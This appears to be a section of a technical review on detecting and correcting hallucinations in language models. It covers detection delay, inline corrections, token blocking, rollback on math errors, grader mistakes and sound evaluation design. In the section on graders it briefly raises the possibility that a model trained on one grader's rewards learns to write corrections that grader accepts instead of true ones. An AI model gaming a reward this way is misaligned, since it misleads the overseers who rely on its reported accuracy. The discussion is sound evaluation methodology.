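### How soon can a detector notice an error?

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats this as a *change-detection* problem, like noticing that a machine in a factory has started to produce faulty parts. The detector watches a stream of measurements that follow one pattern before the change and another after it. It should fire soon after the change but rarely before. Two measures describe how well it does:

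- *Run length to false alarm* is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms. A run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token.
- *Detection delay* is the number of tokens between the first hallucinated token and the alarm.

CUSUM, the standard method, keeps a running total of the evidence:

total = max(0, previous total + log(*p*₁ / *p*₀))

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the current token's measurements in hallucinated text, and *p*₀ is their probability in faithful text. The total grows while the text looks hallucinated and shrinks towards zero while it looks faithful. The detector fires when the total reaches a threshold.

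The theory also provides a lower bound on the average delay, which holds approximately when false alarms are rare:

delay ≥ ln(run length) / *D*

*D* is the average amount of evidence in one hallucinated token. Itkin used 33 measurements per token, including token probabilities and signs of whether a source document supports the text, and estimated *D* at 3.5. For a run length of 100, the bound is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. This is rough because it treats each token as independent evidence, and a different way of estimating *D* gives 1.6.

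Real detectors are much slower. Itkin tested several on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from source documents and in which people marked the hallucinated passages. These are the results for a run length of 100:

| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
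| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with a running total | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens. The two recurrent networks in the table detected under a third of the onsets, with an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens on those they detected. When Itkin included the onsets they missed, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

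The two delays differ so much because the shorter one averages over only the caught onsets, while the longer one also includes the misses, counting each as a delay of all the tokens left in the text. Suppose a detector catches 3 of 10 onsets, each after 12 tokens, and the other 7 texts continue for 80 tokens after the onset. The average delay is 12 tokens for the caught onsets and (3 × 12 + 7 × 80) / 10, or about 60, for all ten. The shorter figure makes a detector that catches only the obvious cases look better than it is. In the table, the fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets.

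An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, because Itkin assumes that the system stops at the first alarm. This probably explains why the last detector in the table caught more onsets when false alarms had to be rarer, 32% at a run length of 200 compared with 19% at 50.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per token is high for a reader. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a completely faithful text would set off roughly one false alarm.

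The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a detector that needs 11 to 13 tokens usually fires after the false statement is complete. The system can then correct it or go back and rewrite it, but can't stop it partway. If the user sees each token immediately, the false statement is already on the screen. Holding back the most recent tokens would hide it but add a short delay.

Itkin's detectors didn't use the model's activations, so probes, which do, might react faster. The analysis suggests that more informative measurements would help more than a more complex network.

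### Correcting the text and continuing

The most complete experiment with inline interventions comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used Gemma-3-12B, an open model from 2025. Their system works in four steps:

1. *Locate.* A probe on the model's activations marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
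2. *Score.* A second probe reads the activations for the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. It fires at 0.7 or above.
3. *Reconsider.* In a separate prompt, the system tells the model that the claim may be wrong. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to match.
4. *Continue.* The system inserts the retraction or correction after the claim, and the model writes on from there.

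The second probe needs the complete claim, so this system doesn't catch an error at its first token. The false claim stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction.

Prasad and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to handle flagged claims better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, first graded many corrections and retractions. The researchers then trained two more probes to predict those grades and used the predictions as the reward. They estimated that the rewards for most of the training cost about $3,800, compared with at least $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

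In the main test, the trained model wrote 32 candidate responses to each alarm. The system chose the most common of the three actions, then the candidate that the reward probes scored highest. On 999 questions about people, medicine, law and citations, Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model. The table gives averages per text calculated from their results for three runs.

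| | Original model | Trained, not interrupted | Trained and interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 63.6 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| False claims written | 17.5 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| False claims fixed or retracted | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Correct claims wrongly changed | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Errors left | 17.5 | 15.8 | 7.4 |

The 58% has three parts:

- *Training* contributes 10 percentage points. The trained model makes fewer false claims even when nothing interrupts it.
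- *The effect on later text* contributes 35 points. With interruptions, the model writes 9.6 false claims per text instead of 15.8.
- *The repairs themselves* contribute 13 points, after subtracting the correct claims that the system wrongly changed.

So most of the improvement comes from the model making fewer errors rather than from the system repairing them. In the interrupted texts, the detector caught 56 of every 100 false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the 56 it caught, the model fixed about 12 (22%), retracted 20 (36%) and mishandled 24 (42%). In one mishandled case, the model had invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court ruling on tax. Instead of withdrawing the name, it suggested that the case didn't exist.

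With one candidate response per alarm, the reduction was 31% when the system recorded the corrections separately and left the text alone, and 57% when it put them into the text. This gain of about 26 points is smaller than the 35 points for later text because uninterrupted texts contain more errors to repair.

The 32 candidates added only about one point. A response averaged around 180 tokens during training, and the system interrupted each text about six times, so generating 32 candidates per alarm adds roughly 35,000 tokens per text, compared with about 1,100 for one candidate. Prasad and colleagues don't report how much longer a reader would have to wait.

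### Did the interrupted texts say less?

The interrupted answers contained 7% fewer claims, which explains little of the improvement. Without interruptions, about 25% of the trained model's claims were false. At that rate, the 59.1 claims in the interrupted answers would include 14.7 false ones, so having fewer claims explains only about 1 of the drop of 6 in false claims. The number of claims that the grader did not mark as false rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.5.

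The count doesn't show whether the claims became vaguer. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare texts from the trained and original models, and it chose the trained model's text 50.9% of the time, but those texts contained no interruptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people like reading texts with interruptions. There were roughly six interruptions per text, and only about half resolved an error. The rest mishandled an error or changed a correct claim.

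The detector rarely raised false alarms, wrongly flagging about 0.9 claims per text, or 2% of those that weren't false. When interrupted, the original model maintained between 29% and 44% of these wrongly flagged claims, while the trained model maintained almost none. Training never rewarded maintaining a claim, even a correct one, so it gave the model no incentive to resist false alarms. The 58% already counts each of these changes as an error. Even if every change turned a correct claim into a false one, the trained model still fixed slightly more claims (about 1.2 per text) than it damaged, so the repairs are worthwhile at any error penalty λ.

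An early mistake by the system could also derail the rest of the text. In one text about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real Supreme Court case, the model wrongly stated that it knew of no such case, then repeatedly made claims about the case and retracted them. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of derailment in about 3% of texts. They expect a more capable model, trained on texts with interruptions, to avoid it.

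A simpler system would let the trained model finish and then delete every flagged claim. Nobody ran this comparison, but the result can be estimated from the published figures. Deletion would leave about 6.2 false claims and 46 other claims per text. The interrupted texts had between 6.5 and 7.4 false claims, depending on how many of the wrongly changed claims became false, and about 50 others. So interruption seems to keep more information than deletion, without removing more errors.

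### Does it matter what the correction says?

Interruptions could improve the later text in two ways. A correction may replace a false premise that would have led to further errors, or a text full of retractions may make the model more cautious, regardless of their content. Prasad and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could insert the same number of interruptions at random points and see whether the later text improves as much. The paper reports no such control, so it's unclear how much of the 35 points depends on the detector finding the right claims.

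The original model's results hint that accurate corrections are not the main reason interruptions reduce false claims. When interrupted, that model fixed only 6% of the caught errors and retracted 15%, but it still wrote 26% fewer false claims than without interruptions. The trained model fixed or retracted 58% of its caught errors, nearly three times the original model's share, and wrote 39% fewer false claims. If accurate corrections were the main cause, the original model should have improved much less. However, the system still chose where to interrupt, and good placement may help even when the correction is poor.

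Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a different test with a kind of control the Goodfire experiment lacks. They took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one, and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. When they substituted a different wrong fact instead, the share fell about as much, and the difference was not statistically significant.

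When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 answers, so the first error didn't usually displace a fact they could otherwise have stated correctly. Caution can't explain the improvement either, because the replacements left no retraction in the text. The models may have benefited from a new start. With only 111 answers, the test could also have missed a moderate advantage for the correct fact.

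Chakrabarti adjusted token probabilities as the model wrote, without correcting any facts. A stronger model scored the candidates for each next token, and where the two models diverged strongly, the system reduced the chance of tokens on which their disagreement was unusual. In the best setting for each of six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the text. Intervening after a first error can therefore prevent later ones, but this method requires running a stronger model alongside, and an operator who can do that could let the stronger model write the answer.

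### Blocking a word before the model writes it

A system can also try to prevent the error instead of correcting it. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes a tool for models that answer from a source document. Before the model chooses each token, a detector examines the most probable candidates and sharply lowers the probability of any that the source doesn't seem to support. To save time, the system can skip this check when the model gives one token a very high probability.

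Beccard tested two detectors. One is a fixed rule that rejects any number not found in the source. The other is a small language model with 68 million parameters, trained to recognize unsupported statements of all kinds. The table gives the number of hallucinations for three open models from 2023 and 2024, without a detector and with each one.

| Model | Number rule | Added time | Trained detector | Added time |
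| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 → 23 | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 157 → 22 | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 | 144% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71 → 25 | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 | 742% |

The number rule removed between 65% and 86% of the unsupported numbers written in digits. Some models wrote numbers as words instead, and counting those lowers the reduction to between 52% and 65%. The rule also blocks correct calculations. If a report gives revenue of 2,400 million for one year and 3,100 million for the next, the model can't write that revenue rose by 29%, because "29" isn't in the report. The rule therefore suits tasks that copy figures from a document, but not tasks that require arithmetic.

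The trained detector made a statistically significant difference only with Llama-2-7B, where an average text took about 82 seconds to generate instead of 10. Beccard thinks it worked there because of how that model divides text into tokens. But the detector checked every token only with Llama-2-7B, so the extra checking may be the reason. The detector is also weak, with an F1 score of 0.39. A false alarm pushes the model towards a word it would not otherwise have chosen, and the model has to continue from that word.

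The 27% reduction for Llama-2-7B is also uncertain because a related detector, not a person, counted the hallucinations. The system may have learned to avoid wording that both detectors flag without making the text more accurate. The grading detector also rated Llama-2 as more prone to hallucination than Mistral, the reverse of the order in RAGTruth.

Methods that adjust a model's output at every step may spoil parts that were already correct. To avoid this, *HALMES* (2026), a method for models that describe images, adjusts the token probabilities only where the model's attention shows signs of a coming hallucination.

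### Going back and writing again

A third option is to return to an earlier point in the text. This works best when a program can check the facts. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested it on mathematics problems:

1. While the model writes, a program picks out each completed equation and calculates both sides, using sample values for any variables.
2. If the two sides differ, the system stops the model and discards everything after the equation.
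3. It adds a note in the model's own voice, which begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values.
4. The model continues from the note. The system does this at most three times per problem.

The wrong equation stays in the text so that the note can refer to it. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing in the meantime. Elimelech and colleagues gave three open models 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each:

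| Model | Correct, uninterrupted | Correct, with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain on flagged answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

To calculate the last column, Elimelech and colleagues later ran the same checks on the uninterrupted answers and compared those that would have set off an alarm with the answers that did. Accuracy on the other answers didn't measurably change. The models wrote 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly while redoing the flagged steps. Each rollback discarded an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens. Checking an equation is much easier than recognizing a false statement about the world, so the alarm comes almost as soon as the equation is complete.

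The checks can't detect a misread problem, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. They also interrupt some answers that would have been right. Qwen3-30B got about 38% of its answers wrong without interruptions, but the system interrupted 53%, so at least 15 of every 100 answers were interrupted unnecessarily. These interruptions seem to have done little harm, since accuracy hardly changed on problems the models already solved consistently.

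The comparison was with uninterrupted answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the error and how much from the pause. Other researchers have added text to a model's reasoning just to make it think longer. Placing notes at random would show how much of the gain comes from the pause alone.

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the objects a model mentions are in the image. If an object doesn't seem to be there, the system returns to the point just before the word, blocks the word and its synonyms, and has the model rewrite the rest. The reader doesn't see the error or any note correcting it.

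A badly timed interruption can do far more harm than a well-timed one does good. *ROM* (2026) cuts reasoning short when the model continues longer than it needs to. One version used a simple trigger, the model's average confidence over the latest tokens. It interrupted derivations midway, wherever the model was briefly confident, and accuracy fell by 20 to 23 percentage points. The exact place of the cut mattered much less. The full system moves back to the end of a coherent step before it intervenes. Without that, outputs were 6.7% longer, probably because the model had to reconstruct the broken step, and accuracy fell by one percentage point (3 of 300 answers).

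## What can make a reported gain misleading?

Every gain reported so far depends on which answers a grader marked correct. Most graders are language models or simple matching rules, and both make mistakes. These mistakes can make a detector look worse than it is, or better if the detector makes the same mistakes.

### How often is the grader wrong?

Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model with web search, to grade long texts. The model picked out names, dates, citations and similar details, and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. To check these labels, they took 100 passages based on Wikipedia, had a language model reword them and plant 904 factual errors, and ran the grader on the altered passages.

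The grader flagged 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%). It never picked out the other 175 as details to check, but it correctly labeled every planted error it did pick out. It also flagged 15.8% of the details it checked in the unaltered text. Errors in real answers may be harder to find than planted ones, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

In a separate check, a person researched 50 details without seeing the grader's labels and reached the same label for 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The check also can't reveal errors the grader missed, because it covered only details the grader had picked out.

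An example shows how much such a grader can distort the results. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 250 are false, the same share as in the 20-claim text. As usual, the detector flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, and the system deletes the flagged claims. The grader labels 80% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones as false, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

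| | Actual | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims in the draft | 25% | 32% |
| Recall | 70% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 14% |
| False claims after deletion | 10% | 22% |
| Break-even λ | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The grader labels 320 claims as false, but 120 of them are true. The detector correctly leaves most of those 120 unflagged, and each of these counts as a miss. The grader also labels 680 claims as true, including 50 false ones. The detector correctly flags 35 of those 50, and each of these counts as a false alarm.

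The tests by Obeso and colleagues exclude errors that the grader never picked out, instead of counting them as true. In the example, this would keep the measured false positive rate at 10%, but recall would still appear to be 48% and the base rate would appear to be 34%.

An evaluator who has audited the grader can correct the base rate. If the grader flags a share *s* of false claims and a share *g* of true ones, then

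actual base rate = (measured base rate − *g*) / (*s* − *g*)

The corrected value here is (0.32 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.25. The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new texts as in the audit.

### Correct answers that don't match

Exact matching, a common alternative for short answers, seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects correct ones whose wording isn't on the list of accepted answers.

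Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that they had graded by exact matching. Of the 62 marked as errors, 40 were actually correct (21 from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open), 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. All 64 marked as correct were correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so 40 out of 62 is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The review was also not fully independent, because ChatGPT proposed the labels and one person checked them with the accepted answers in view.

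If exact matching rejects 15% of the correct answers in the 100-answer example, the selective risk appears to be 30% instead of 18%. With λ = 1, the score with the detector falls from 42 to about 26, and the score without it falls from 20 to 2. The detector's measured benefit only changes from 22 points to 24, because the grading errors lower both scores by similar amounts.

The TriviaQA results of Terven and colleagues were similar. Correcting the reviewed labels changed the learned selector's advantage over the P(True) filter only from 0.0183 to 0.0180, although all the other responses kept their exact-match labels. A comparison between two systems can therefore hold even when grading errors make the absolute figures wrong. It may not hold if one system writes longer or more unusual answers, because exact matching rejects such answers more often.

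### When one grader does both jobs

Many researchers use the same grader to label the detector's training examples and to judge the final result. The detector can then learn the grader's mistakes. Suppose the detector in the 1,000-claim example fires on 70% of the claims this grader would label as false and 10% of those it would label as true, whatever the facts:

| | Actual | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
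| Recall | 58% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| False claims after deletion | 15% | 14% |
| Break-even λ | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The system deletes 147 true claims but appears to delete only 68. An independent grader would count most of the extra deletions as false alarms. The example is extreme because a real detector is unlikely to copy the wrong labels as fully as the correct ones.

In the study by Obeso and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the long texts for both training and testing, so the probes could have scored well by learning its habits. When Claude Opus 4 labeled 224 of the test texts, the AUC of both probes they tried rose by about 0.01. That makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, but two models from the same developer may share mistakes. The mathematics problems are better evidence because their labels depended on whether the final answer was right. The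 LoRA probe still had an AUC of 0.88 on them, so it can't have learned only Claude's habits.

Terven and colleagues used exact matching both to train the selector and to judge it. The selector may therefore have partly learned which wordings match the accepted answers, though its advantage remained after the partial review.

The risk is greater when the grader also helps train the model. In the Goodfire experiment, Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels for both the detector and the reward probes. A model trained this way may learn to write corrections that Gemini accepts rather than true ones, so a different grader needs to confirm the 58% reduction. The most convincing check would be for people to grade a random sample of texts from both systems without knowing which system wrote each one. They would also have to check the claims the detector didn't flag.

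### Choices made on the test data

If an evaluator tries many thresholds on the test questions and reports the best one, part of the gain is luck. Six of the ten answers in the earlier list were correct. A useless detector that ranks them at random has a one-in-six chance of putting three correct answers at the top, and would then appear to reach zero risk at 30% coverage.

None of the main studies clearly tuned a threshold this way. The closest case is the SimpleQA experiment by Obeso and colleagues, who tried a range of thresholds on the test questions and reported the main results at 0.5 without explaining the choice. It was probably a default, since 0.5 is the middle of the scale. Phalod did take the threshold for coverage at 10% risk from the test results.

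A gain can also mislead if the evaluator uses the test data to choose a score's direction, meaning whether a high score marks an answer as right or wrong. Li and colleagues report more than 1,100 AUCs for four models in OpenHalDet, and none is below 0.50, although many are only just above it. Useless detectors should land below 0.50 about half the time, so the evaluation probably reversed a detector's scores whenever this raised the AUC. Reversing the scores would turn the AUC of 0.36 that Phalod found for TinyLlama into 0.64, but an operator would first need labelled answers to find out that the score pointed the wrong way.

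### A change of questions

A detector can rank answers equally well on two sets of questions but be useful on only one. The learned selector of Terven and colleagues had an AUC of 0.787 on NQ-Open, yet it did worse there than refusing every question. That AUC is slightly higher than the P(True) filter's on TriviaQA, where the filter was worth using. Qwen3-14B was wrong much more often on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA, where the probabilities had been calibrated.

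How researchers select questions can matter as much as what the questions are about. Because Obeso and colleagues left out the borderline TriviaQA questions, their AUC of 0.98 doesn't predict the AUC on all the questions a user might ask.

### Gains from answering less

Even random abstention reduces the number of wrong answers, and the SimpleQA results below show how large this effect can be. The middle row for each model is calculated by withholding answers at random until coverage matches the detector's.

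| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no detector | 21.2 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, random abstention | 5.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detector | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no detector | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random abstention | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, detector | 1.3 | 9.9 |

With Llama-3.3-70B, the detector removed 45 wrong answers, but random abstention would have removed 41. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector removed 65, and random abstention would have removed 64. The detector's contribution is the difference, which for Llama is about four more correct answers and four fewer wrong ones. A headline about "83% fewer wrong answers" would have credited the detector with reductions that random abstention would also have produced. Obeso and colleagues avoid this by reporting accuracy on attempted questions, which random abstention wouldn't change,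 together with the share attempted.

### Detectors tested under different settings

Researchers have tested new detectors on different models, questions and prompts. SelfCheckGPT, for example, looks for contradictions between repeated answers, and its first test used biographies written by GPT-3. The first test of ICR Probe, which reads a model's internal activity, used four question sets and much newer models. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, to compare 16 detectors on the same answers with the same labels.

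On TriviaQA with Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy has an AUC of 0.70 in OpenHalDet but 0.81 in the study by Obeso and colleagues. A new detector with an AUC of 0.75 would therefore look better than semantic entropy if compared with the first figure and worse if compared with the second. The studies differ in at least three ways: OpenHalDet samples five answers instead of ten, groups them with a much smaller model than GPT-4.1, and keeps the borderline questions. Perplexity scores about the same in both studies (0.79 and 0.81), so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't make their results comparable.

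Even under one protocol, the ranking of hallucination detectors depends on the model being tested. In OpenHalDet, a probe called SEP ranked third on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, but twelfth of 17 entries with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

A shared protocol also has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini grades every answer, including computer programs that the evaluator could run instead. Li and colleagues also had to adapt some detectors. LN-Entropy is supposed to average over several sampled answers, but if their probabilities are missing, the code uses the single original answer. With Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy has exactly the same AUC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets, probably because this substitution made the two detectors identical there.

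### From weaker models to stronger ones

Nearly all the detector experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025, so an operator with a stronger model has to guess how well the results apply to it. OpenHalDet shows that a detector's performance can change sharply even within one family of models. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, a version of SelfCheckGPT had the highest AUC of all the entries, 0.92. With Llama-3.3-70B, its AUC was 0.72 and it came thirteenth. SAPLMA, a supervised probe, fell only from 0.92 to 0.87.

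Obeso and colleagues found a related pattern when they used probes from one model on texts from another. All the probes did better on texts from smaller models. A likely reason is that a large model's text contains correct facts that the smaller model behind the probe hasn't learned, so the probe flags them as errors.

Grading also becomes harder as the model improves. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, about the rate of GPT-5 with web search on SimpleQA. A grader that flags 80% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones would give an error rate of 19%, and about four in five of the reported errors would be correct answers. A detector could then look poor only because its labels differ from the grader's.

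### What a sound experiment includes

An evaluator needs several comparisons to separate the detector's contribution from the intervention's. The table shows these comparisons for the 100-answer example. The system acts on 34 answers in every row except the first and last. As before, a check corrects half of the wrong answers it is applied to and makes one sixth of the correct ones wrong.

| Answers the system acts on | If withheld: correct / wrong | If checked: correct / wrong |
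| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 34 at random | 40 / 26 | 63 / 37 |
| 34 flagged by the detector | 54 / 12 | 73 / 27 |
| 34 chosen by a perfect detector | 60 / 6 | 77 / 23 |
| All 100 | 0 / 0 | 70 / 30 |

The random row shows what the intervention achieves without a detector, and the perfect detector sets the upper limit. The real detector's result is about 70% of the way from the first to the second. The last row shows whether the operator needs a detector. If checking everything had given 80 correct answers, the detector would be worth using only to save time or money.

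The evaluator should also:

- *Fix the threshold in advance*, using separate questions.
- *Report every outcome*, including correct answers withheld and, for checks, the numbers repaired and broken.
- *Measure cost and delay* for the complete system, including any draft that it has to write before the detector can act.
- *Give confidence intervals.* In the example, 12 wrong answers out of 66 is a risk of 18%, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 29%. With ten times as many questions, it would run from about 15% to 21%.
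- *Repeat the test on a second dataset* without refitting the detector or changing the threshold.

When two systems answer the same questions, the confidence interval should be calculated for the difference between their scores. Terven and colleagues did this by resampling the questions and training runs with replacement 10,000 times and comparing the systems on each sample. In their reinforcement learning tests, matching the penalty to the threshold in the prompt raised the average TriviaQA score by 0.036, twice the selector's gain of 0.018. But the changes in the three training runs were +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019, and the interval included zero. The selector's three gains were all between 0.016 and 0.020.

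Very low coverage causes a similar problem. At the 85% threshold, the P(True) filter left only two answers on TriviaQA, with a selective risk of 0%, and one on NQ-Open, with a selective risk of 100%.

None of the main studies includes everything on this list. The search experiment by Dong, Qin and Shah has the most complete comparisons. It includes never searching, always searching, searching at random and a perfect detector, and it reports delays and uses two question sets. Terven and colleagues have the strongest statistics. They fixed their thresholds and main comparisons before the test, reported confidence intervals and used a second dataset. They compared their filters with the unfiltered model and with refusing every question, but not with random abstention or a perfect detector, and they timed the experiments rather than how long a user would wait.

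Obeso and colleagues compared their abstaining system only with the same model without a detector. They used one set of questions and gave no confidence intervals, but they reported enough figures for a reader to work out the results of random and perfect abstention. Prasad and colleagues compared interrupted texts with uninterrupted ones from both the original and the trained model, but they didn't test interruptions at random points or report the delay.
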